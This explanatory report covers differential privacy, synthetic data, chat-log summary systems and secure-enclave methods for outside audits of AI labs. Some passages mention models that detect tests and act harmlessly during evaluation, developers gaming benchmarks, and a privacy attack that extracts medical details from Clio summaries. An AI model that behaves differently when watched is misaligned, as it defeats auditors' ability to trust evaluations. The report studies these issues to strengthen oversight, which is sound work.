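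Synthetic records that match all these tables are much harder to make. Ullman and Vadhan (2020), in *PCPs and the Hardness of Generating Synthetic Data*, proved that no efficient private algorithm can produce records that are accurate on every two-way table for every possible file. An efficient algorithm here is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of attributes. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, an assumption that nearly all modern cryptography shares. In outline, it goes as follows:

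1. Fill the file with messages that carry valid digital signatures, and encode them so that anyone can check a signature with many small tests, each of which looks at only a few columns.
2. Every real row passes all the tests. If the synthetic records match the tables, some synthetic rows must pass nearly all the tests too.
3. Anyone can decode such a row into a validly signed message. If that message was in the file, the release has exposed a real record. If it wasn't, the algorithm has forged a signature, which the assumption rules out.

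Noisy answers avoid the problem because a list of counts contains no row to decode.

This obstacle is only one of computing time, whereas the trade-off between accurate cell counts and an accurate total holds even with unlimited computing power. The general methods with proven accuracy keep a weight for every possible row, and 100 yes-or-no attributes allow about 10^30 rows. The result is also a worst case, since ordinary test files don't consist of encoded signatures. Practical methods are often accurate on real data, but nobody can guarantee in advance that they will be accurate on every table.

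### Naming the tables in advance

In June 2026, Ghazi and colleagues showed that the task becomes manageable when the requested statistics overlap in a simple way. The overlap can be drawn as a graph with a dot for each attribute and each statistic, and a line from each statistic to every attribute it uses. The graph's treewidth measures how far it is from a tree, whose treewidth is 1. Computing time grows exponentially with the treewidth, but only as a fixed power of the number of attributes and statistics.

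If the auditor asks how many failures involve each of the 100 attributes, each statistic links one attribute to the pass or fail label, so the graph is a tree. Asking about all 4,950 pairs of attributes raises the treewidth to 99, which makes the method useless. Ghazi and colleagues' result also covers nested categories like those in the US census, so an audit could use topics that divide into subtopics.

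The method fits row weights to the noisy answers by solving an equivalent problem with just two variables per statistic, rather than one for every possible row. The hard step is finding a row that violates a constraint. On a tree-like graph, a program can build that row a few attributes at a time. The solution needs at most two distinct rows per statistic.

An auditor who names the tables in advance can therefore get records that are accurate on those tables, though not necessarily on others. The records might give accurate counts of failures in Korean and in chemistry, but an inaccurate count for chemistry questions in Korean. The lab has to compute noisy versions of the named tables first, so the auditor could use those instead of the records. The records are more convenient, because ordinary software can read them and their figures add up.

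### How labs can make synthetic transcripts

Free text has far too many possible rows for any method based on tables. With a 50,000-word vocabulary, there are about 10^470 possible 100-word texts. Researchers instead start with a language model trained on public text, which can already generate plausible conversations, and use the private data to adjust the model or select from its output. These methods learn from the whole file at once, so they can use much smaller values of ε than methods that rewrite each text separately.

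In private fine-tuning, the lab trains the model on the real transcripts:

1. For each transcript in a random batch, it calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make that transcript more likely.
2. It limits the size of each change, adds the changes together, and adds noise to the sum before updating the model.
3. After many rounds, it has the model write new transcripts. This is post-processing, so the model can write any number of them with no further privacy loss.

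In private selection, also known as private evolution, the model never trains on the real transcripts:

1. The model writes a large set of candidate texts.
2. The lab finds the candidate closest in meaning to each real transcript, counts how often each candidate came closest, and adds noise to the counts.
3. The model writes variations on the candidates with the highest counts, and the lab repeats the comparison.

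Ponomareva and colleagues describe a third approach, in which the lab gives a model many private examples in parallel prompts and adds noise as it combines the model's predictions for each next word. The privacy loss usually grows with the length of the output. A fourth approach steers an unchanged model with noisy numbers calculated from the private data. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) describes one such method, EPSVec, which measures how the model's internal activity differs between real texts and texts the model wrote itself, adds noise to that difference once, and applies the result at every step of writing.

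### How much of the content survives

In *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation*, Pang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also steer the model. They turn each private text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, group the lists, and add noise to the centre of each group. A diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes, then writes texts close in meaning to those noisy centres.

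They tested two sets of 2,000 synthetic texts, one of peer reviews for an AI conference and one of medical abstracts. To test the reviews, they trained a classifier on them and had it predict the scores of real reviews on a five-level scale. They graded the classifier by macro-F1, which counts both misses and false alarms and gives rare scores as much weight as common ones. To test the abstracts, they trained a small model on them and measured how often it correctly predicted the next word of a real abstract.

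Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026), in *ContinuousBench*, argue that tests like next-word prediction can reward matching a text's style without recovering any of its facts. They built a harder test from about 200,000 texts on invented creatures that no model could have seen. They trained a model on synthetic versions of the texts and asked it about facts that each appeared in about 200 of the originals.

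The table shows the results for the first of the two language models that Pang and colleagues tried, followed by those from ContinuousBench.

| Task | ε | Private selection | Private fine-tuning | Guided diffusion | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review scores (macro-F1) | 1 | 13.3% | 20.1% | 24.9% | Not given |
| Next word in medical abstracts | 1 | 22.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 34.6% |
| Facts found in about 200 texts | 10 | 0.2% | 3.9% | Not tested | 92.5% |
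| Facts found in about 200 texts | 100 | Not tested | 13.7% | Not tested | 92.5% |

The "no privacy" figure for abstracts comes from training on real abstracts, and the figure for facts comes from synthetic text made without noise. The private selection result on the facts task came from a smaller model than the other results in those rows, but that model still reached 86.3% with non-private synthetic text.

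Guided diffusion comes close to real data on medical abstracts, but its score barely changed when Pang and colleagues relaxed ε from 1 to 4, which suggests that the test depends mostly on general medical style. They also acknowledge that the models may have seen the abstracts in their original training. The reviews were published after the models were released, and the results on them are poor. A classifier that gave every review the same score would get a macro-F1 of 13% if half the reviews had that score. With the second language model, fine-tuning got 29.2% and guided diffusion got 28.7%.

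The results for facts are more worrying for an auditor. Most of the facts were lost even when each appeared in 200 separate records and ε was 100. A fact that appears in that many records isn't anyone's private detail, and an ε of 100 is far too weak to be a meaningful guarantee. An auditor who judged the transcripts by how realistic they looked would miss this loss, because the synthetic texts scored 0.73 at ε = 10, compared with 0.83 without privacy, on a standard measure of how closely a collection of texts resembles the original, where 1 is the maximum.

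Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning loses facts because names and numbers are unusual words that require large changes to the model, and limiting the size of each change affects these words most. Training the final model privately on the real texts, with no synthetic text in between, improved the results only slightly, so most of the loss seems to come from private training itself. In a second test on real news articles, private synthetic text started to help only once a fact appeared in around 600 articles.

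Any of these methods would probably erase a pattern that appears in 12 of 10,000 conversations. An auditor might still use the resulting transcripts to see what common requests look like, or to test whether analysis software runs.

The share of failures among synthetic transcripts may also have no relation to the real failure rate. In fine-tuning, the lab usually puts a label such as "pass" or "fail" at the start of each text and later asks the model for new texts with a given label. Ponomareva and colleagues note that the lab can request the labels in their real proportions or in equal numbers. In the guided diffusion experiments, the number of texts for each label was fixed before the method used any private data. The auditor needs a separate noisy count of the real labels to estimate the failure rate.

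### Why a synthetic transcript proves nothing about a real conversation

An auditor might find a synthetic transcript in which a model explains how to make a nerve agent. The language model that wrote the transcript could have produced it from public training data alone, or by combining a harmless chemistry conversation with an unrelated one in which a model ignored its instructions. It could also have closely copied a real conversation. The auditor can't tell from the file which of these happened.

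The auditor can't resolve the question with more analysis either, because no private release can confirm a single event. If the auditor starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the conversation took place, seeing the transcript can raise that to at most 2.7% at ε = 1, ignoring the small allowance for δ.

At ε = 100, the privacy guarantee would not prevent the model from copying whole conversations, but the auditor still could not tell copied transcripts from invented ones. The auditor can at most use a synthetic transcript as a reason to ask the lab for real ones.

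### Summaries of chatbot logs

AI companies already study their own chat logs and publish summaries of groups of conversations instead of individual transcripts. The best-documented system is Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). One model describes each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions, and another model writes a title and short summary for each group. The system drops groups that are too small, and another model rates how well each summary protects privacy.

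Clio has no formal guarantee. Its protection depends on models following instructions, and its developers wrote that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to rich text descriptions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a system at Google that does satisfy differential privacy:

1. It converts each conversation into a list of numbers and uses a private clustering method to choose the centres of the groups. Each conversation belongs to the nearest centre, but the system never publishes which conversation went where.
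2. It adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups whose noisy size is below a threshold.
3. It samples conversations from each remaining group, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200.
4. It adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords.
5. A language model writes the summary from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

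The last step is post-processing, so the guarantee holds even if the model does not follow its instructions. The total ε is the sum of the amounts used for clustering, group sizes and keyword counts, plus 1 if the system also builds the keyword list from private data.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified, non-private version of Clio on public chatbot conversations. The table shows the share of the non-private version's topics that also appeared in Urania's summaries, and how often an AI judge preferred Urania's summary to the non-private one.

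| Total ε | Topics covered | Judge preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | 91% | Not given |
| 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 5 | 8% | 64% |

Urania found about 3,700 groups at ε = 17 but only 300 at ε = 5. Liu, Cohen and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the clustering method, which produces fewer usable centres as the noise grows and puts some of them where there are no conversations. Better private clustering might help. For now, a setting with a fairly strong guarantee misses most topics, and rare ones, including unusual safety failures, are probably among the first it misses.

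The judge's preference is weak evidence that the private summaries are good. When an AI model scored the summaries separately on a scale of 1 to 5, both the private and non-private ones averaged below 1.4. The private summaries were about equally similar in meaning to their nearest non-private counterparts at every ε, but that measure doesn't account for missing topics.

Urania's summaries can't show an auditor a new kind of failure unless the keyword list has words for it. The published results can also include a topic that nobody discussed, because Urania gives an empty group random keywords if noise raises its count above the size threshold.

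### Clio opens to outside researchers

Anthropic renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" in August 2026 and reported on a pilot in which outsiders used it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by research groups at Stanford and Oxford and by METR, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

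The researchers wrote questions, such as what type of guidance a person was asking for, and Claude answered them for every conversation. They saw only the grouped answers and the size of each group, not the conversations. Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, user privacy problems, its own confidential information, and details that might help people break its usage policies. Otherwise they were free to publish unfavourable findings.

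Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the company altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups it reviewed in each study, and told the researchers why. These groups accounted for 3.0% to 4.3% of conversations and described how users got around Claude's safeguards. The redactions are small and have an obvious justification, but a safety auditor would particularly want to see those groups.

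Errors were hard to catch because nobody could compare the groups with the underlying conversations. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude data. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the model.

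Anthropic also warns that the group names tend to exaggerate safety problems, partly because the instructions to the model favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour. For example, the system might label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Running the system twice on the same data also produces different groups. Anthropic therefore advises against using the groups to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead. Insights can still show an auditor what kinds of problem might exist.

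Dropping small groups is another limitation, because a rare failure is most likely to be in one of them. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted identifying strings such as email addresses among 3,000 artificial conversations. Summaries that quoted the conversations leaked these strings in 50 of 52 groups. Requiring at least 25 conversations per group and redacting identifiers stopped the leaks, but reduced the number of published groups from 54 to 32.

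### Testing Clio's privacy

In *CLIOPATRA*, a paper for NeurIPS 2026, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz showed that an attacker could recover private details from a local copy of Clio. The targets were artificial medical chats mixed with real public conversations. When the attacker knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom, the attack revealed the person's medical history in up to 65% of the target chats, compared with 22% for guessing from those facts. The details it extracted were almost always right. Clio's automatic privacy rating flagged none of the 163 summaries from which the attack had confidently extracted a diagnosis.

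The experiment did not use Anthropic's live system or any real user's medical data. It also assumed that the target's chat was among those analysed. If a study sampled one conversation in 1,000, the particular chat an attacker wanted would nearly always be missing from the sample.

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. By their account, the company responded promptly, commented on how feasible the attack was, and acknowledged the overall risk from such attacks. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and limits on who could use Clio. The researchers doubt that such measures are enough without a formal guarantee.

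Anthropic commissioned its own audit of the data from the pilot. According to the appendix, a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the groups that Anthropic planned to publish. The team identified no one and found no violation of Anthropic's threat model, which sets out the attacks the system should withstand. It did link one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy violation, but it plans to require more users per group in future studies.

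Annamalai and colleagues disagree with Anthropic about whether an attacker could realistically get their own conversations into a study. Anthropic says this is possible but far too difficult for the reward, because it samples randomly from a very large number of conversations and reveals the sampling period only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's details in advance, and that malicious users already hold conversations with Claude in bulk. They think an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than the most likely one.

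The Imperial College audit can't settle this, because the team worked from finished results and could not influence what went into them. But the audit is reasonable evidence that someone who only reads the published groups will struggle to identify a user.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on a version of Urania. The diagnoses it reported were correct 15% to 51% of the time at ε = 25, depending on the language model, and 58% to 100% of the time at ε = 50. For Clio, the figure was 100%. The formal guarantee at ε = 25 doesn't ensure this much protection, since it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 72 billion, but the noise still made the attacker's answers unreliable in practice.

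In *Research highlight*, Ted sees this as a familiar pattern, in which even a weak formal guarantee protects people better than informal safeguards. But he adds that Clio may not have needed differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly. He wrote that soon after the first version of the paper appeared in March 2026. Anthropic has since published the groups from all three pilot studies and hopes to expand the programme.

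## What does the guarantee protect in an audit, and when is another method better?

Differential privacy hides what any one record adds to a release, but not the patterns the records share. A noisy release therefore protects the people whose conversations are in a file, but it does almost nothing to protect a lab's trade secrets, because most of these are patterns that run through all its records. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, treats exposing a developer's trade secrets and exposing people who appear in sensitive data as separate risks of outside access.

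### Which secrets the guarantee covers

| What a lab may want to keep back | Does DP protect it? |
|---|---|
| Users' conversations | Yes, if the unit of privacy is the user |
| Hazardous content | Only if it appears in very few records |
| Test questions | Only if the unit of privacy is the question |
| Model internals | No |
| Failure rates | No |

At a small ε, the release can depend very little on any single conversation that contains working instructions for a nerve agent. But a model that gives the instructions once may well give them again, and if 500 conversations contain them, the guarantee allows a synthetic transcript to repeat them, though current methods would probably garble the details. A table of labels is safe because it contains no text, and it protects test questions for the same reason. In both cases, most of the protection comes from leaving out the text rather than from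 adding noise.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what developers may want to hide about a model, including its weights, architecture, training methods and data, exact version, and safeguards. None of these secrets belongs to a single evaluation record. For example, an evaluator who can see the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word needs fewer runs for a precise result, but may also be able to work out the size of the model's internal layers. Every query reveals a little about the same secret, so hiding any one query does not protect the secret.

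Written reasoning poses a similar problem. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a proposal by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to examine models partway through training. Evaluators would need large amounts of raw reasoning, which Apollo considers a diffuse risk to the developer's intellectual property. Apollo would limit that risk by keeping the work on the developer's machines and restricting how much data can leave them.

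The release is meant to report failure rates, and noise large enough to hide them from a competitor would also hide them from the auditor. In the self-harm category, for example, anyone who saw a noisy count at ε = 1 could still tell that the model fails about 15% of the time.

In a study that pools labs' results, a lab could ask for the company to be the unit of privacy. With six labs, ε = 1 and no cap on the failure rate counted for each lab, the noise in the average rate would be about ±50 percentage points. If the labs agreed in advance to count any rate above 5% as 5%, the noise would fall to ±2.5 points, which is still too much for most safety statistics.

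### One user or one question with many records

A guarantee for single conversations is weaker for a user who has many of them. With δ at zero, an ε of 1 per conversation becomes an ε of 50 for a user with 50 conversations, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 5 × 10^21. To give that user an ε of 1 across all 50 conversations, the lab has to use 50 times the Laplace noise, which widens the range around a failure count from ±3 to ±150.

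The lab can reduce this by capping contributions. If most users have five conversations or fewer, it can keep at most five from each, picked at random, and the range shrinks to ±15. But capping makes heavy users count for less, so if failures tend to happen to people who use the model all day, the capped file will understate the failure rate.

Gaussian noise can help when a user's conversations cover many topics. If each user may add at most one conversation to each of 50 categories, the Gaussian noise in each count has to grow only by a factor of √50, or about 7. User-level protection is feasible, at least for a product with many users. Google published a histogram with a user-level ε of 1 for the Recorder app on Pixel phones, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025), which summarises a Google Research post.

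Test prompts are harder to protect, because labs run the same prompt many times to see how much the answers vary. Suppose the 10,000 conversations came from 200 prompts with 50 runs each. The lab needs noise of about ±3 in the failure count to hide a single run, but ±150 to hide whether a prompt was in the test. That is more than the total of 120 failures.

Changing the number of runs per prompt would not reduce the noise in the failure rate, which stays at ±1.5 percentage points whether each prompt has 5 runs or 500. With 500 runs, the number of failures and the noise in that count would both be about ten times as large. Only more prompts reduce the noise in the rate, and reducing it to ±0.1 points would take about 3,000 prompts.

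The lab could instead cap the number of failures it counts for each prompt. Suppose three prompts each cause 30 failures and another 30 prompts cause one each.

| Most failures counted per prompt | Count before noise | Noise at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (no cap) | 120 | ±150 |
| 30 | 120 | ±90 |
| 5 | 45 | ±15 |
| 1 | 33 | ±3 |

A cap of five removes most of the failures from the three worst prompts, the ones an auditor would most want to know about. The lab also has to pick the cap without looking at the results, or use some of the privacy budget to choose it.

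The cap of one gives the number of prompts that ever caused a failure. This count is useful for assessing safety because a real attacker can also try the same prompt 50 times. The result, 33 out of 200, is accurate enough to act on, but the count can't distinguish a prompt that works 60% of the time from one that worked once.

### Tests with nobody in them

If the lab or the auditor wrote every prompt, the file may contain no one whose privacy needs protecting, and the noise would then make the auditor's figures less accurate without benefiting anyone. The main exception is personal information that the model repeats from its training data. The lab may still worry about hazardous answers or leaked questions, but it can black out dangerous passages or have the auditor read the file at the lab.

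Records of real use contain customers' conversations or, for internal use, those of the lab's own staff. A lab has far fewer employees than customers, and a colleague may recognise a conversation from its subject alone. The case for differential privacy in an audit is therefore strongest for statistics on real use.

An auditor who has access to the model can also make new records and read every answer. Estimating a failure rate of 0.3% from these records, with a typical error of a quarter of that rate, takes about 5,300 conversations, which would contain about 16 failures. With randomised response at ε = 1, the noise alone raises the number of conversations needed to 1.6 million.

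New records can't replace old ones when an auditor needs to know what users asked, what an agent did during an incident, or how a model behaved before the lab withdrew it. A rerun must also use the right model. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could test one version and sell another, and suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it.

Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that a deceptive model could therefore look harmless during an evaluation, and that outside evaluators need to examine the model's internals. Records of real use are valuable to an auditor partly because real use gives the model fewer signs of a test.

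### Four other ways to give an auditor access

Each of the following methods lets an auditor work with real records or a real model.

| Method | What the auditor sees | Whom they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| On-site reading under confidentiality terms | Real records | The lab trusts the auditor to keep secrets, and the auditor trusts the lab to show everything |
| Remote analysis with approved outputs | Results that the lab has cleared | The auditor trusts the lab to run the code on the right data |
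| Secure hardware | Whatever output both sides agreed on | Both trust the chip maker, the cloud provider and the software |
| Cryptographic methods | A result, sometimes with a proof | Both trust the mathematics and the software |

For a single auditor under contract, on-site reading is usually better than a private release, because the auditor can run every check that the real records allow. Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement, while an AI system summarises information too sensitive to share directly. They note that companies already give confidential information to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers under controlled terms. The Hugging Face investigators worked largely this way. But on-site reading is slow, and outsiders have to trust the auditor's account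 of what the records contained.

Differential privacy is better when the results will be public or go to many people. None of the other four methods limits what a published figure reveals about a user, so a lab may want to combine them with noise. Google did this with the Recorder app, using a small language model to analyse the data inside secure hardware that released only a noisy histogram.

Remote analysis lets auditors work without traveling, but it may reveal their methods to the model's owner. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a query system, proposed by Trask and others in 2023, that let auditors write many kinds of test but required the model's owner to read and approve all their code.

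Cryptographic methods require the least trust in other people and are the furthest from practical use on large models. A zero-knowledge proof lets a lab prove, without revealing the private inputs, that it ran a stated calculation. Bucknall and colleagues found that two proposals to audit models this way both assume the lab can see the whole audit. They knew of no work on proving that a lab isn't logging what an evaluator sends it. Bricman's *Hashmarks* (2023) hides only the answers to a test. The benchmark contains a scrambled fingerprint of each correct answer, so a developer can check whether the model's answer matches without learning the correct one. This works for short, exact answers but not for judging a whole conversation.

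### How secure hardware works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a lab and an evaluator can use one together:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign statements about itself, and it encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a temporary key.
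2. As the software loads, the chip calculates a fingerprint of each layer and signs the full list. This signed list is called an attestation.
3. The lab and the evaluator each compare the fingerprints with those of software they have inspected. If everything matches, the lab sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the test.
4. The enclave runs code that both sides have approved, releases the agreed output, deletes everything and shuts down.

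The cloud provider would have to collude with the chip maker to see inside the enclave. The approved software could still leak data, so each side wants to read all the code, but the code may be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues designed a similar system for safety benchmarks. It also lets users verify that they are talking to a model that passed, which addresses the worry about swapped versions in a way that attesting only the test would not.

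### The double-blind pilots

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, first tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that neither side used anything secret. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's test. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, and all but 71 seconds went on writing, reviewing and approving the calculation. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, which a frontier lab would want to hide.

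The 2026 pilot used real confidential material. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the auditing nonprofit AVERI tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed and covered topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

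The scale was small. The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip and was the cheapest and fastest in a family Google had released a year earlier. Trask and colleagues don't give the number of prompts or any scores. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and small-scale figures, and no safety score for the model became public.

AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them, so the auditor got real evaluation records with no noise. The prompts came from a benchmark and included no user conversations, so differential privacy would have added no protection.

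OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google DeepMind was unable to see the prompts or the answers. The technical report, whose authors come from Google, OpenMined, AVERI and the other partners, supports a weaker claim. It acknowledges three gaps:

- Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and removing it would have taken too much engineering work. The evaluators could not inspect all the code or restrict it to the agreed list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
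- Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that its fingerprint is right, because each build uses private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

Each of the three gaps means AVERI has to trust the company it was testing. The pilot protects well against prompts ending up in Google's training data by accident, but it is considerably weaker against a company determined to copy the test than the phrase "cryptographic guarantee" suggests.

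Speed seems to be a minor obstacle. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of under 5% for the computing overhead, and say that legal agreements and code review take up most of the effort. The slowdown is larger when auditors look inside a model. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report tests by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. The enclave slowed ordinary use by about 7%, but slowed a tool that records the model's internal activity by about 33%. Most of the tool's slowdown occurred because it switches off a shortcut that bundles instructions to the graphics chips, so the enclave has to encrypt many separate messages. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, sells the enclave service used in the tests, but they publish the breakdown and expect a better-designed tool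 to avoid part of the slowdown.

Frontier models need many chips working together, which nobody in the pilot tested. NIST, the US government's standards agency, has announced that its AI centre, CAISI, will research private evaluation methods with OpenMined.

### Protecting the auditor's tests

Bucknall and colleagues describe a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other wants to hide. They think the evaluator's need for privacy gets too little attention. Differential privacy can't help with that need, because an auditor who tests a model through the lab's ordinary interface sends the lab every prompt in plain text before there are any results to add noise to.

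Evaluators may keep a test hidden for several reasons. A model that has seen the questions in training may score well without having the ability the test measures. Questions about weapons or hacking can themselves be dangerous. And a developer who knows how a test is scored can raise a model's score without improving the model.

They compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position and air pressure, and polluted less during it. An AI developer wouldn't need to look for such signs, because it runs the computers and usually knows when a test is taking place.

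Benchmark contamination is well documented. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 31 models that, by their reading, found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half. That study covered mathematics benchmarks, and there is much less evidence that labs misuse an auditor's confidential prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that contracts and rules against logging "have long kept external test prompts confidential". They work at Google, a company that auditors would have to trust, but their account still suggests that enclaves mainly replace a lab's promise of confidentiality with a protection that an auditor can partly check.

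### Objections to restricting access

Secret tests are hard to criticise because the lab and the public can't tell whether a poor score reflects a dangerous model or a badly written test. Bucknall and colleagues find this argument compelling. They suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators, and that evaluators could be more open about tests on less sensitive subjects.

Secrecy also prevents the lab from helping the auditors. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of the same benefit from deeper access and more information about the model. They accept that evaluators would sometimes rediscover what the lab already knew, but think the independence may justify this duplication. This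 seems right for a final check on a lab's claims, but less so for an audit meant to find as many problems as possible.

Enclaves, remote analysis and private releases all work best when the auditor knows the question in advance, but serious problems often turn up while someone is looking for something else. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in found faked log entries because they had the transcripts. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators need access that goes beyond testing a model from the outside, with security measures for both sides. Pour Demain's later test, on which Tlaie worked, shows that an enclave can support this kind of access, but the two sides still have to agree on each analysis before it runs.

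Auditors also have little power to insist on any of this while audits are voluntary, because a lab that dislikes the terms can refuse the audit. Bucknall and colleagues note that a badly drafted law could give auditors too much power and put model security at risk. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million from January 2028. MINT Research reports that Carly Tryens of AVERI, who wrote its account of the pilot, thinks rules of this kind require security and privacy in audits but give little guidance on how to achieve them.

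## Can an auditor rely on noise that the audited company adds?

An auditor can rely on this noise only partly. The auditor can use cryptography to check the noise within seconds, but the company can leave out failures before it adds any noise, and the auditor can't detect that omission from a proof about the noise.

A lab that adds noise to its own safety results before releasing them benefits if the noise hides failures, whereas the US Census Bureau adds noise to figures about other people and gains little if a town appears to have 40 fewer residents. Brundage and colleagues warn that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

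The company can also use the noise as an excuse. Biswas and Cormode (2022) write in *Verifiable Differential Privacy* that a dishonest publisher may have a "perfect alibi". It can blame the noise for any discrepancy, and it can't reveal the noise to settle the matter without giving up the privacy that the noise provides.

### How much the noise can hide

In the 1,000-category test with 30 failures, each separate noisy answer has a standard deviation of 2.8 failures. Noise that the company adds honestly lowers a figure by k or more failures with probability ½·e^(−k/2), so about 5% of the time it lowers the figure by 4.6 or more.

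Suppose the auditor later learns the true counts, perhaps from a leaked file, and objects only to shortfalls that properly generated noise would produce less than 5% of the time. The lab could then hide four or five failures in any one figure without the auditor objecting. That is about 15% of the 30 total failures and over a third of the 12 in the worst category, but nearly all of the failures in a category with five.

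Noise becomes a less plausible excuse for missing failures the more often the lab removes them. If the lab took three failures off each of 12 monthly totals, no single month would look odd, because properly generated noise removes three or more 11% of the time. But such noise would remove 36 or more over the year only about 0.03% of the time.

A lab could also draw the noise many times and publish the result it likes best. The lowest of 1,000 draws is typically about 13 failures below the true count, which would turn 30 failures into 17.

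All these tests require the auditor to know the true count. An auditor who has only the release can't detect a shortfall, so the lab could delete 25 of the 30 failures without ever having to attribute the shortfall to noise.

### Why orderly records don't show that the data is complete

Synthetic records are consistent by construction, so the file would be just as consistent if the lab had deleted the 12 failures in the worst category before generating it.

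If the lab adds noise separately to the total and to each category, the auditor can make one weak check, because the noisy total should be close to the sum of the noisy categories. With 1,000 categories, the noise alone typically makes these two figures differ by about 90 failures, so the auditor would notice only a very large change to one of the figures. If the lab removes failures before adding noise, both figures fall together and the check doesn't detect the removal.

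The auditor may know from the test's design that a category should have 40 conversations. That helps the auditor detect whether the lab dropped conversations, but not whether it relabelled failures as passes.

### Facebook's missing users

The data Facebook released to misinformation researchers had a long-lasting omission. *Facebook Condor URLs Data Release* (Messing, 2020) describes the dataset, which Messing's team launched in January 2020. It covered 38 million web links and counted how often people saw or interacted with them, by month, country, age and gender. It also broke down the US figures by users' political leaning, which Facebook estimated from the political pages they followed. Researchers got access through Social Science One, an academic consortium.

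Facebook released noisy answers, not synthetic records. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* says that counts can be negative, and that the published number of shares for a link can be lower than the published number of shares without clicks. The unit of privacy was a single action, such as one person sharing one link. According to Ted, in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, Facebook set the noise so that 99% of users had an ε of 0.41 for each type of action, and 96.6% had an ε of 1.69 across all types, with δ at one in 100,000.

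The dataset left out links with fewer than about 100 public shares, and Facebook added noise to that threshold too. Ted notes that the dataset's paper omits how much privacy budget this step used, so outsiders can't calculate the total privacy loss.

The noise had little effect on large totals. Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, followed clicks on 1,231 news sites over four years and found a signal-to-noise ratio above 100,000 in the totals behind their main averages. They restricted the study to the most-viewed 1% of sites because the noise left little usable signal for the least popular ones.

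Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, warn that noise can make a relationship in a regression look weaker or stronger than it is, or even reverse its direction. They developed corrections that give valid linear regressions and descriptive statistics, but with larger standard errors.

The sharing threshold distorted some results far more than the noise did. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in *Addendum to: Research note*, compared the dataset with a representative sample for December 2018. Fake news made up 10% of clicks in the dataset but 2.5% in the sample, because people who see fake news are more likely to share it publicly.

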